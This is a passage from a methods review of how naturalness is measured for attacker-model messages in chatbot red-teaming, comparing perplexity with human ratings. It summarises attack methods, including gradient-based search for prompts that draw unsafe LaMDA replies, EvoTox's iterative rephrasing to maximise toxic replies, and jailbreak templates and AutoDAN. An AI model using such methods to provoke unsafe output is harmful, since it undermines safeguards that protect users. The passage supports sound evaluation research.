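People don't drop letters at random, so the figures for dropped characters are only a rough guide to real typing errors. The dialect figure for tweets is more informative because people wrote both versions. The original tweets, in African American Vernacular English, had nearly three times the perplexity of other people's rewrites in standard English. For the passages, a rule-based program converted standard English into dialect, and its versions in Indian and Singaporean English had 3.99 and 4.92 times the perplexity of the originals. The effects were smaller in a set of reasoning problems, where dropping 5% of characters multiplied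 perplexity by only 1.43.

If a tester keeps only attacker messages with low perplexity, she will tend to throw out slang, dialect and typing errors, so her test users will mostly write in standard, error-free language.

Tidying up the human messages can also distort the comparison. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three chat models rewrite personal stories and scored the results with the smallest GPT-2. The average perplexity was 22.8 for the originals, 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

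### The scoring model

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) shows that a text's perplexity depends heavily on the model used to score it. The researchers used several models to score the same real user messages from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Llama3-8b-Base gave them a perplexity of 98.29, and its chat-trained version gave them 26.19. The researchers also trained the base model further on about 344,000 WildChat conversations from other users, so that it learned to write the user's side. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, is the same size as the base model but gave the same messages a perplexity of 5.60.

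A bigger scoring model doesn't necessarily give a lower perplexity. On the WildChat messages, a Llama base model with 1 billion parameters gave a perplexity of 37.68, while one with 8 billion gave 98.29. On PRISM, another collection of conversations, the two were close (84.00 and 89.98). When the researchers added a short description of what the user wanted, the bigger model gave the lower perplexity on PRISM, at 40.86 against 53.54.

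These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kang and colleagues, who found that the chat version of Qwen3-14B was much worse than its base version at predicting Reddit comments. Kang and colleagues also report a perplexity of 5.3 for human messages to chatbots under the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, while the figure from Naous and colleagues for a similar model, the chat version of Llama 3 8B, is about five times as high. One likely reason is that Kang and colleagues left out opening messages, which have no conversation before them. Formatting may be another reason. Kang and colleagues gave their base models a plain transcript with a label for each speaker, a format that will have appeared in the models' training data. A base model given the special markers of a chat format may well do worse.

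Perplexity also depends on the scoring model's training data. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so a question about COVID will raise its perplexity score however naturally the question is worded. Simple scoring models are more limited still. The 5-gram model used in EvoTox, a red-teaming study, predicts each word from only the previous four, so its score cannot show whether a message fits the conversation.

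### Why different tokenisers give different perplexities

A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens, and each family of models has its own. Suppose that two models give a 100-character message exactly the same probability, with a total surprise of 60 nats. (A nat is the unit of surprise when one uses natural logarithms.) One tokeniser splits the message into 20 tokens and the other into 30:

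20 tokens: 60 / 20 = 3 nats per token, so perplexity = exp(3) ≈ 20.1

30 tokens: 60 / 30 = 2 nats per token, so perplexity = exp(2) ≈ 7.4

Two models can predict a message equally well and still get very different perplexity scores. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) explains that a larger vocabulary raises perplexity because the model has more tokens to choose from.

The usual remedy is to divide the total surprise by something that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, such as the number of words, characters or bytes. (A byte is a unit of computer storage, and a plain English letter takes up one.) *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the most common version, bits per byte:

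bits per byte = total surprise in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example now get 60 / (100 × 0.693), or about 0.87 bits per byte. A reader can also convert a published perplexity if she knows how many bytes the average token covers. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives about 4.73 bytes per token for English web text. At that rate, a perplexity of 20 is log₂(20) / 4.73, or 0.91 bits per byte. Chat messages full of typing errors would need their own figure, because misspelled words usually break into more tokens. Some papers, such as *zip2zip* (2025), instead report perplexity per byte. Those values lie between about 1.5 and 2, which would be very low for a perplexity per token.

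Bits per byte also depends partly on the tokeniser. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) calculated it for untrained models that gave every token the same probability. These models would all tie if the tokeniser had no effect, but the score on English text was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenisers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte. The calculation doesn't show how much of these differences remains after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can do all of three things: give its best score only to the true probabilities, give equal scores to equal predictions, and make untrained models tie.

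A tester can avoid most of this by scoring everything with one model, but the tokeniser can still distort comparisons between different kinds of text. This distortion probably explains the strangest rows in Yang's table. Tokenisers tend to break Khmer script, and words with every other letter in capitals, into many small pieces. After the first piece or two, the rest are often easy to predict, which lowers the text's perplexity. Dividing by bytes wouldn't make Khmer comparable with English, since a Khmer character takes three bytes. A tester who works in several languages needs human messages in each of them.

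### Copying, context and the chatbot's replies

An attacker model can get a low perplexity by copying earlier turns. Suppose the user in the leap-year conversation sends the same objection three times, word for word. If the scoring model's context includes the earlier turns, the second and third copies will have very low perplexity. One of Wang and colleagues' sentences scored 140 by itself and 17 when the researchers wrote it out twice, which means the second copy had a perplexity of only about 2.

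People repeat themselves when they argue, so a copied message isn't always unnatural, but models also repeat messages by accident. Naous and colleagues found that UserLM-8b sometimes repeated an earlier message exactly, and they had to filter these repeats out of their simulations. Scoring each message with and without the earlier turns helps to find copies. A message that scores 140 alone and 2 in context is almost certainly a copy. The sentence about Nero dropped from 188 to 40, as one would expect of text that follows from the earlier turns without copying them.

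The score also depends on what else is in the scoring model's context. When Naous and colleagues included the description of what the user wanted, the perplexity of the WildChat messages under Llama3-8b-Base fell from 98.29 to 48.13. If a tester gives the scoring model the attacker's instructions, the attacker's messages will probably score as more predictable than they would seem to someone who reads only the conversation.

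The average perplexity should leave out the chatbot's replies, because chatbots often write much more than their users. If the chatbot wrote nine tenths of the tokens, the average would mostly measure its writing rather than the attacker's. The average should also leave out speaker labels such as "User:", which are easy to predict and appear on every turn. The replies still affect the score as context, so two attackers' scores are comparable only if they talked to the same chatbot.

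Long conversations can also raise the perplexity score. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, which a few long replies will fill. The tester then has to cut the earliest turns, and a message that refers back to them will score higher than it would if they were included.

### One bad message in a long conversation

Suppose an attacker writes ten messages with 200 tokens in total. Nine of them are sensible and contain 190 tokens, with an average surprise of 2 nats in each message. The tenth is 10 tokens of gibberish with an average surprise of 6 nats. The average over all the tokens is

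(190 × 2 + 10 × 6) / 200 = 2.2 nats

The perplexity of the nine sensible messages is exp(2), or 7.4. Including the gibberish raises it to exp(2.2), or 9.0. Few readers would suspect from that score that one message in ten made no sense.

This is how Kang and colleagues calculate perplexity: they add up the surprise of all the messages and divide by the total number of tokens. It suits their purpose, which is to compare models over thousands of messages. Other ways of combining the same ten messages give very different results:

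| Method | Nine sensible messages | All ten messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise over all tokens, then take the exponential | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Average the log perplexity of each message, then take the exponential | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Average the perplexity of each message | 7.4 | 47.0 |
| Take the highest perplexity of any message | 7.4 | 403 |

All four calculations are legitimate, and a paper could call any of the first three "average perplexity". The third gives great weight to a few extreme messages, which also makes the averages in Wang and colleagues' tables hard to interpret.

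Adding nonsense to a text can even lower its perplexity, because the score is an average over the whole text. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives the example of a Chinese message meaning "Auntie: Don't be too tired [haha]". Its perplexity fell from 17.21 to 5.85 when a long string of nonsense words was added in front of it. The nonsense must have been easy for the model to predict, perhaps because it was repetitive.

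The highest score is the best of the four for finding a broken message, but it also produces false alarms. A perplexity of 403 is quite normal for a short text, so "lol ok" might be flagged as easily as gibberish. The highest score also tends to rise with the number of messages, because each one is another chance for a high score. Evaluators should therefore compare it with the highest scores in human conversations of similar length, and read the messages that stand out. They should also check the lowest scores, because copied messages turn up there.

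### What a paper needs to report

A reader can interpret a perplexity figure only if the paper gives:

- the exact scoring model, including its size and whether it had chat training
- the unit, which may be perplexity or log perplexity, per token, word or byte
- which text went into the average, and whether that included opening messages, speaker labels or the chatbot's replies
- what the scoring model read beforehand, in what format, and where the tester cut off long conversations
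- any cleaning of the messages before scoring
- how the researchers combined tokens, messages and conversations, along with the spread of scores and the lengths of the messages
- the score of comparable human messages under the same settings

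## How people are asked to judge naturalness and how far they agree

Perplexity can't show whether a reader would believe a real user wrote a message, so researchers also ask people. They have to choose the wording of the question, how much of the conversation raters see, what form the answers take, who the raters are, and whether to mix in unlabelled real examples. Changing any of these can change the result even when the messages stay the same.

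### One message or the whole conversation

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of having crowdworkers judge chatbots. Workers judged either single replies or whole conversations, and rated one chatbot at a time or compared two side by side. No method was best in every case. Comparing two replies worked well when one chatbot's replies clearly fitted the conversation better. Comparing whole conversations was better at catching patterns that build up over several turns, such as consistently long replies. Rating one chatbot at a time worked well for models that differed only slightly in quality, such as two sizes of the same model.

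Red-teaming studies, in which a model plays the user, must also choose between having raters judge single messages and whole conversations. If an attacker model makes the same objection about leap years in five slightly different wordings, a rater who sees only one message will find nothing wrong with it. A rater who sees the whole conversation may notice, but a single score for the conversation won't show which messages are repetitive. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a stress test for chatbots, avoids both problems by having raters read the full transcript and rate every user message. Four postgraduate students rated 80 conversations this way, with at least two ratings for each. They judged whether a real user with the stated background would write the message, given its length, vocabulary and tone, so a misspelled message might be natural from one user and odd from another.

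### Rating scales

In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that explains a classifier's decisions, and tested it partly on conversations that GPT-5.1 had written. They asked five members of their own research group to rate how realistic each conversation was, from 1 ("completely unrealistic") to 5 ("completely realistic"), and to justify their scores. The raters considered whether the user's messages resembled authentic questions, showed a consistent level of knowledge and stayed on topic. The average score was 3.75, which the researchers call reasonable.

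The SIMXAI score of 3.75 is hard to interpret because the raters saw no real conversations. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included real users' sessions with an AI assistant among its simulated ones, and the real sessions averaged only 4.03 out of 5 for naturalness. Its full simulator scored 3.88, and two weakened versions scored between 3.31 and 3.38. If the SIMXAI raters were equally strict, 3.75 is close to the score of a real conversation, but it is well below that if they would have given real conversations 4.9. The SIMXAI score also comes from only eight conversations, and the study doesn't report how far the five raters agreed.

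Raters can still use a scale to compare two generators without seeing any real examples. In *UXSim* (2026), ten graduate students rated logs of simulated people using a search engine. One simulator averaged 4.1 for human-likeness and the other 1.9, and the students preferred the first in 92% of comparisons. They saw no real logs, though, and might have rated those higher than either simulator's.

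Scores from different studies aren't comparable. Smith and colleagues point out that people are less reliable at placing one item on a scale than at comparing two. Groups of raters also drift over time, and the first item a rater sees can affect later scores. Testers comparing a new attacker with an old one should therefore have the same people rate both.

### Choosing between two texts

Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *clem*, showed one annotator pairs of conversations about the same booking task. In each pair, one conversation came from a collection of human dialogues and the other had a language model as the customer. The annotator judged the generated conversation more natural in 19 of 50 pairs when the customer was Qwen2.5-32B, and in 8 of 50 when it was Llama-3.3-70B.

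GPT-4o had rated the same two simulators without seeing the human conversations, giving Qwen 4.65 out of 5 and Llama 4.42. The annotator also put Qwen first, but preferred the human conversation to Llama's 84% of the time, despite Llama's high rating. The researchers rightly warn that the two results aren't directly comparable. One judge was a model and the other a person, and only the person saw the human conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with a model as the only judge. Its ratings of writing style ranked simulated users differently from a test of whether it could tell them from real users.

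One annotator's choices can't show whether other people would agree. The assistant's side of the conversation also differed within each pair, which may have influenced the choice. The sample is small as well. The 95% confidence interval for 19 out of 50 runs from about 26% to 52%, so the annotator may have had no preference between Qwen and the human customers.

Detecting small differences takes many judgements. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw two documents and chose the one they thought a human had written. In 54% of the 1,999 judgements, they chose the document whose writer had been warned about AI detection. The large number of judgements made this difference statistically clear. By the usual formula, a study needs about 1,200 independent judgements for a four-in-five chance of detecting a 54–46 split.

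Raters asked "Which is more natural?" may choose the better-written text instead of judging realism, which is what "Which one is real?" asks them to do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the second question in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. They recruited 360 people online and showed them a user's earlier messages with two candidates for the next one. They collected 600 judgements for each simulator and type of conversation, six per item. In chatbot conversations, people took the message from the researchers' best simulator for the real one 57% of the time (±5 points).

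If the two kinds of message were alike, people would pick each half the time, so 57% means that the messages differ in some way and that people misread the difference. It doesn't mean that the simulator is more realistic than a real person. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which asks a model the same question, also treats accuracy well above or below 50% as a sign of a noticeable difference. It runs every comparison twice with the order swapped, because model judges can favour whichever text comes first.

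### Guessing whether a person wrote it

In the third design, raters see one text at a time and judge whether a person or a machine produced it. In *q2d*, Bitton, Cohen-Ganor and colleagues (2023) used PaLM, a large Google language model, to turn search questions into short conversations. They mixed 100 of these with 100 human-written ones. Three raters with science or engineering degrees, none of them an author, labelled all 200, knowing that half were synthetic.

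The majority vote was right 50.5% of the time, and the individual raters were right 50% to 55% of the time. All three raters agreed on 26% of the conversations, close to the 25% expected if they had guessed at random. Even when all three agreed, they were right only 51.9% of the time, or on about 27 of 52 conversations.

The researchers conclude that people struggle to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. That is plausible, because the conversations are mostly short factual questions, such as who directed a film and whether it was based on a novel, and there are few ways to ask those. But three people choosing at random would have produced similar figures. The result is also of little use for judging adversarial dialogues, where an annoyed user can sound unnatural in far more ways.

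Raters who mostly answer "human" can seem good at recognizing real dialogues even when they can barely tell them from generated ones. In the PersonaForge study, raters called 75% of the real sessions human, but they also called 72% of the simulated ones human, and their overall accuracy was 51.6%. Studies of this kind therefore have to report the answers for real and generated texts separately.

Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero when people can't tell the two kinds apart:

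d′ = z(share of machines called machines) − z(share of people called machines)

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked in groups of three over text chat and then said which of their teammates were AI. Excluding "not sure" answers, they called 37.7% of AI teammates and 33.1% of human teammates AI. Converting each share into standard deviations on a normal curve and subtracting the second from the first gives d′, a measure of how well people told the two apart. The result is about 0.12, close to the study's own figure of 0.117, which was not reliably above zero.

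The participants also rated how human each teammate seemed, and these ratings differed clearly, averaging 5.40 for people and 5.10 for AI. A yes-or-no guess loses information because a teammate who seems slightly odd and one who seems ordinary both count as "human". A scale can record that difference, provided that raters also use it on real people.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two raters label 100 messages as follows:

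| | Rater B: natural | Rater B: unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: natural | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: unnatural | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 messages, which sounds good. But each of them calls 80% of the messages natural, so they would often agree even if they labelled messages at random in those proportions. Both would say "natural" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "unnatural" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance:

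κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who agree on 80% of messages can have very different kappas, depending on how often they use each label. If each calls half the messages natural, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each calls 90% natural, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11. In the second case, the raters never agree that a message is unnatural, so their agreement can't be used to identify unnatural messages. Readers therefore need to know how often each label was used to interpret a kappa.

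On a scale with several levels, a near miss should count for less than a wide one. Xu, He and Fung (2026), in *REDACT*, used a weighted kappa for this reason. They rewrote the logs that AI agents leave behind so that the logs no longer gave away trade secrets, and two annotators scored 50 rewritten logs for naturalness from 0 to 10. A written guide divided the scale into five bands. A log in the top band looked like a normal log with no visible sign of processing, and one in the middle band had some steps that looked deliberately blurred. The average score was 7.14. The weighted kappa was 0.643, calculated on the bands as

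κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A two-band disagreement therefore counts four times as much as a one-band disagreement. A value of 0.643 means that the average squared gap between raters was about 36% of that expected by chance.

The same annotators agreed more (0.804) on how useful the logs would be to an auditor. "Natural" may be a vaguer idea than "useful to an auditor", even with a written guide. But the naturalness scores also varied less (standard deviation 0.95, compared with 1.54 for usefulness), and kappa tends to be lower when the items are similar.

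Nobody rated the original logs, so the annotators' agreement doesn't show whether the rewritten logs look as natural. The researchers did use Qwen3-8B to score both versions, and average perplexity rose from 2.78 for the originals to 3.78 for the rewritten logs.

### Can people still recognise machine text?

People often can't recognise AI-generated content. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of whether people can recognise various kinds of it. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 participants, cast doubt on whether people do better than chance. The other 13 had only 336 participants in total and reported accuracies from 54% to 78%. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which 4,600 people judged personal profiles correctly 50–52% of the time and training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

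But annotators' accuracy depends heavily on the generator. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw two conversations with the same user profile and picked the one with the real user. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, 61.8% when the model had been fine-tuned on real conversations, and 49.5% with the fully trained simulator. The general-purpose models were easy to identify because they wrote too neatly and made almost none of the mistakes that people make.

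How well people recognise machine text also depends on the rater. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites evidence that people who use language models for writing every day recognise it well. This fits the gap Guo and colleagues found between frequent ChatGPT users and people who had never heard of it. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used simulated social media discussions, 58 participants were right at least 80% of the time. Most of them said they had relied on style, and some said the AI discussions were too wordy.

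Raters may do no better than chance even when there is a difference to detect. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared sessions in which a real or simulated user worked with a coding assistant. They mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, and the study concludes that the two are generally indistinguishable. But the confidence interval runs from 40.5% to 51.6%, so the annotators' true accuracy could be as high as 59%. A model judge in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) later distinguished the same simulator's sessions from real ones almost every time.

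### Who the raters are

Researchers who rate their own system's output know what result they hope for, and their close colleagues may too. Readers can't check whether the five SIMXAI raters were fair. Using outside raters who don't know which texts are generated avoids this problem. Expertise is still useful, though. Smith and colleagues note that trained experts tend to agree with each other more than crowdworkers do, so fewer experts are needed to detect a difference.

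Many raters have never read real chatbot logs and have to guess what users write. Lv and colleagues analysed 16,000 real sessions and found that users corrected the assistant in 38.7% of the sessions with more than one user message. Someone who expects polite, complete requests might find a curt correction artificial. In the study's blind test, raters mistook a quarter of the real sessions for simulated ones. Showing raters some labelled real conversations beforehand should help, as long as those conversations aren't also in the test.

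Raters may also mark an adversarial message down because it is unpleasant. For example, a rater asked whether anyone would write a bigoted rant may say no because they think nobody should. A tester can check for this by including real hostile messages. If those also score badly, the ratings partly measure distaste, and the tester should compare the attacker's messages with the real hostile ones rather than with polite conversation.

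Small panels make all these biases harder to detect. The percentages in the PersonaForge study are consistent with two raters judging 16 transcripts of each kind. If so, the gap between the real sessions (75% judged human) and the worst simulator (62%) is four judgements out of 32.

### What low agreement can mean

The PersonaForge raters had a kappa of −0.04 when they guessed which sessions were real, so they agreed no more than they would by chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the simulated sessions have no common giveaway. They may be right, since real and simulated sessions also got similar naturalness scores. But low agreement can also come from a vague question or inattentive raters.

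Carelessness among raters is the easiest problem to test for. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) included one obviously bot-like conversation among those its 20 raters judged, and excluded the four raters who either failed to mark it as a bot or didn't finish the study. Several such conversations would make a better test, because a rater who guesses has a fair chance of passing a single one. Researchers can also show a rater the same clear-cut item twice, some time apart, and check whether the answer changes.

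If raters catch the planted fakes but disagree about the rest, the remaining texts may simply be very similar. This makes the TRACER result more convincing than the q2d one. TRACER's annotators recognised general-purpose models almost every time, so they were evidently paying attention, and their failure to recognise the trained simulator can be attributed to the simulator itself. The weakened simulators in PersonaForge provide a similar check on raters, though they were not bad enough to make the test easy.

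When the question is vague, each rater tends to be consistent but applies a different standard. For example, one rater marks a dialogue down for spelling mistakes, while another marks it down for having none. Written reasons, which SIMXAI required, reveal these differences. The remedy is to ask narrower questions. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) splits the realism of simulated users into eight dimensions, including the emotions they express, what they seem to know, how much they write, and the errors they make. If agreement rises when raters judge these separately, the original question was probably too vague.

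Agreement shouldn't be the only goal. Smith and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers tried several wordings of a question and kept the one with the highest agreement. Taken too far, this method would favour questions like "Does this message contain a spelling mistake?", because nearly everyone agrees on the answer, even though it is little help in judging whether a user would send the message.

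Ratings can also be useful when raters disagree, because averaging many ratings cancels out some of the noise, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' study of GPT-2. Repeating the ratings with new people shows whether the averages are stable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this with three separate groups of people, who all carried out and rated the same 165 tasks. The agreement between the groups gives a realistic upper limit on how closely a simulated user could be expected to match them.

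## Red-teaming studies that report both perplexity and human ratings

If perplexity can substitute for human judgement, the two should agree on the same adversarial prompts. Few red-teaming studies compare them. Google researchers did so in 2024, as did a team led from the Politecnico di Milano in 2025. Both groups concluded that the measures agreed, but they tested single prompts rather than conversations.

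### Five methods in the same order

Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, searched for short prompts that make LaMDA, a Google language model, reply unsafely. Their method, GBRT, uses a classifier to score the safety of LaMDA's reply, calculates how a small change to the prompt would change that score, and adjusts the prompt to make the reply less safe. It repeats these steps many times.

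The researchers tried four versions. In the plain version, the classifier reads both the prompt and the reply, and in the "response-only" version it reads just the reply. A third version adds a "realism loss", which penalises improbable wording. In the "fine-tuned" version, the program adjusts a language model that writes the prompts instead of adjusting the prompts directly. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the attacker model that Perez and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning (RL), called the RL baseline below.

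The researchers collected 200 prompts from each method and scored them with LaMDA. Two co-authors then rated 50 prompts per method, in shuffled order, for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. The perplexity column below is based on the assumption that the published figures are natural logarithms.

| Method | Log perplexity | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL baseline | 4.77 | about 118 | 5.00 |
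| Fine-tuned | 6.94 | about 1,030 | 2.89 |
| Realism loss | 7.94 | about 2,810 | 2.29 |
| Plain | 11.18 | about 71,700 | 1.73 |
| Response-only | 11.28 | about 79,200 | 1.35 |

Perplexity and human ratings rank the five methods in the same order. There are 120 possible orders, so the match is unlikely to be chance. The last step in the ranking is less certain on perplexity. Raters saw a clear difference between the plain and response-only versions, but perplexity barely separates them because they differ by only 0.10 in log perplexity and each figure has a standard error of about 0.05.

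The raters don't seem to have given prompts low coherence ratings because they disliked toxic content. They rated the response-only prompts the least coherent, but also much less toxic (1.85 out of 5) than those from the other three GBRT versions (3.16 to 4.54).

### What the match hides

All the methods generated prompts of six tokens, and perplexity is high and unstable for texts that short. The researchers also scored 200 prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot. These had a log perplexity of 4.56, close to the RL baseline's 4.77, but many of them are full sentences, so the lengths don't match. Nobody rated the human prompts for coherence, so it isn't clear what score they would have got.

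Language also complicates the comparison, because a language detector classed every fine-tuned prompt as German and every RL prompt as English. The researchers describe the German as grammatical apart from some words run together, yet the raters gave it only 2.89. The raters may have marked it down for the joined words, or they may not have read German well; the researchers don't report which. Perplexity isn't comparable between languages either, and LaMDA was trained mostly on English.

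The realism loss is the most interesting case, because it trains the prompts on nearly the same quantity that the researchers later measured. During the search a prompt doesn't yet consist of definite words. Each position holds a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, and the penalty is

realism loss = −Σᵢ Σᵥ qᵢ(v) × ln p(v | earlier tokens)

Here qᵢ(v) is the weight on token v at position i, and p is the token's probability under an ordinary language model. When all the weight at each position is on a single token, the penalty equals the prompt's total surprisal, which is its log perplexity multiplied by the number of tokens. Perplexity would be expected to improve because the optimization penalizes it directly.

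Prompts from the realism-loss version had perplexity about 25 times lower than those from the plain version, and their coherence was rated 0.56 points higher on the five-point scale. Wichers and colleagues report that these prompts usually still had repeated words or words stuck together. They had also removed German words from the vocabulary for the realism-loss version but not for the plain one, which could account for some of the gain in either measure.

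The RL baseline's prompts are coherent but repetitive, like those from Perez and colleagues' original attacker. All ten randomly chosen examples in the appendix are about an "unsafe" or "offensive" word. Drawing 400 prompts instead of 200 raised the number of different successful ones only from 22 to 24. A tester who relied on either perplexity or human ratings would still choose this method, because both are applied to one prompt at a time.

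The correlation of 0.78 between the two raters' coherence scores is no evidence that they could agree on which of two prompts from the same method was more coherent. Most of the variation in the scores lies between methods, with the RL baseline at 5.00 and everything else below 3. Even if the raters agreed only on the general quality of each method, and their scores for prompts from the same method were unrelated, the published averages and standard errors imply that their correlation over all 250 prompts would still be about 0.77.

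### A survey about ease of reading

Corbo, Bancale and colleagues used more raters and more readable prompts in *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025). Their program, EvoTox, takes a question from a standard test set, has a language model rephrase it in several ways, and keeps the version that draws the most toxic reply. It repeats this for up to ten rounds.

The researchers compared EvoTox's prompts with three other kinds. The reference prompts were random questions from the same test set, which they describe as human-validated (not human-written). The "Jailbreak" prompts used well-known templates designed to get a chatbot to break its rules. The third kind came from AutoDAN, an earlier program that generates jailbreak prompts automatically.

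Their scoring model was a 5-gram model trained on English novels. They chose it because large language models are also trained on slang, program code and other languages, which they thought would distort the scores. The choice has another advantage that they don't mention. A 5-gram model predicts each word from only the previous four, so an attacker gains much less by repeating a long passage than under GPT-2. However, an ordinary question about computers may score badly because novels seldom discuss them.

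The EvoTox paper defines a good perplexity score as one that is both low and close to that of human text, although its chart is labelled "the lower the better". EvoTox's average perplexity was close to that of the reference questions and significantly lower than Jailbreak's or AutoDAN's.

The human raters were 81 people from the researchers' personal and professional networks, nearly all with good English. Each of the 60 questions showed two prompts and asked which was more fluent, and by how much. Ten questions covered each pairing of the four kinds of prompt. In the table, 1 means everyone found the first kind much more fluent, −1 means everyone found the second much more fluent, and 0 means no preference overall. The kappa columns give agreement beyond chance, first with all five possible answers and then with "much more" and "slightly more" merged.

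| Comparison | Mean preference | Standard deviation | Kappa, five answers | Kappa, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTox against reference | −0.14 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| EvoTox against Jailbreak | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| EvoTox against AutoDAN | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Reference against Jailbreak | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Reference against AutoDAN | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
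| Jailbreak against AutoDAN | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

People slightly preferred the reference questions to EvoTox's prompts and clearly preferred both to the Jailbreak prompts. Corbo and colleagues conclude that this ranking matches the perplexity scores, and that perplexity was therefore a suitable proxy for fluency in their setting.

That is a reasonable reading for three of the four kinds of prompt. The ranking omits AutoDAN, whose results are hard to fit in. The reference questions beat Jailbreak by 0.63 and AutoDAN by only 0.15, so AutoDAN should beat Jailbreak comfortably, but people who compared the two directly had no clear preference. The three kinds that were ranked would also fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

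In the row comparing the reference questions with AutoDAN, most raters also had strong preferences, although the mean of 0.15 is close to neutral. The standard deviation of 0.89 is possible only if most answers were "much more fluent" in one direction or the other, and the kappa of 0.69 means that people largely agreed about each pair. Nearly everyone probably strongly preferred the reference question in about six of the ten pairs and the AutoDAN prompt in the other four. If so, AutoDAN's prompts vary a great deal, and the average describes hardly any of them.

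The wording of the question also limits the conclusion. The researchers wanted to know how "human-like" the prompts were, but they defined fluency for the raters as the "ease and clarity" with which someone can read and understand a text. Realistic prompts can be tedious to read. For example, people wrote many jailbreak templates by hand, and a real user may well paste one into a chatbot. The survey therefore supports the claim that EvoTox's prompts are readable, but it doesn't show whether they are realistic.

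### Why agreement between averages isn't enough

Neither study reports a correlation between perplexity and ratings across individual prompts. Both compare averages for whole methods, which can agree perfectly even when, within each method, the prompts with lower perplexity get lower ratings. The invented example below has three methods with three prompts each. Each cell gives a prompt's log perplexity, then its rating out of 5.

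| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 3, rated 3 | 4, rated 4 | 5, rated 5 | 4, rated 4 |
| Method B | 5, rated 2 | 6, rated 3 | 7, rated 4 | 6, rated 3 |
| Method C | 7, rated 1 | 8, rated 2 | 9, rated 3 | 8, rated 2 |

Within every method, the prompts with higher perplexity have better ratings, although the averages in the last column make low perplexity look like a sign of naturalness. The method with the lowest average perplexity has the best average rating, the method with the highest has the worst, and the correlation between the averages is −1. A tester who kept only the prompt with the lowest perplexity from each method would end up with ratings of 3, 2 and 1, and would discard the prompt rated 5.

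This could easily happen in practice. Method C might often produce ungrammatical prompts, which would raise its perplexity and lower its ratings overall. Within each method, the most predictable prompts might be stock phrases that readers find dull or artificial. Tan and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in a chat model's answers.

The correlation across all nine prompts is −0.32. This apparent weak support for perplexity comes entirely from differences between the methods, so the tester has to calculate the correlation separately for each method.

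A researcher who only needs to choose between attacker models can rely on agreement between average perplexity and average human ratings, provided that it holds for models like hers. If she plans to discard individual prompts with high perplexity, or to reward an attacker during training for each predictable message, she needs to know that perplexity also tracks human ratings among messages from a single method.

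Wichers and colleagues could have checked this with their own data, since they had ratings for 50 prompts per method and could calculate a perplexity for each. With 50 prompts, a correlation of about 0.28 in either direction would be statistically significant. The RL baseline would have to be left out because all its rated prompts got a 5, and a correlation can't be calculated when the ratings don't vary.

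The EvoTox survey is less suited to this purpose because every question compared prompts from two different methods. The researchers could still check whether people's preference for EvoTox's prompt over a Jailbreak prompt was stronger when the perplexity gap was wider, but ten pairs are too few for a firm answer.

### Earlier studies of altered text

Before chatbots became the usual target, researchers mostly attacked text classifiers. In a typical attack, they swapped words in a real film review until the classifier changed its label, for example from positive to negative. Several teams asked people whether the altered text still looked natural. None of the three studies below used perplexity to measure naturalness, but they compared other automatic checks with human judgements, and they show how much requiring natural text can reduce an attack's success.

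Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed people a shuffled mix of real and altered film-review sentences. People correctly judged whether a sentence was real 69.2% of the time. One alteration changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical and roughly keeps the meaning, but few reviewers would write it.

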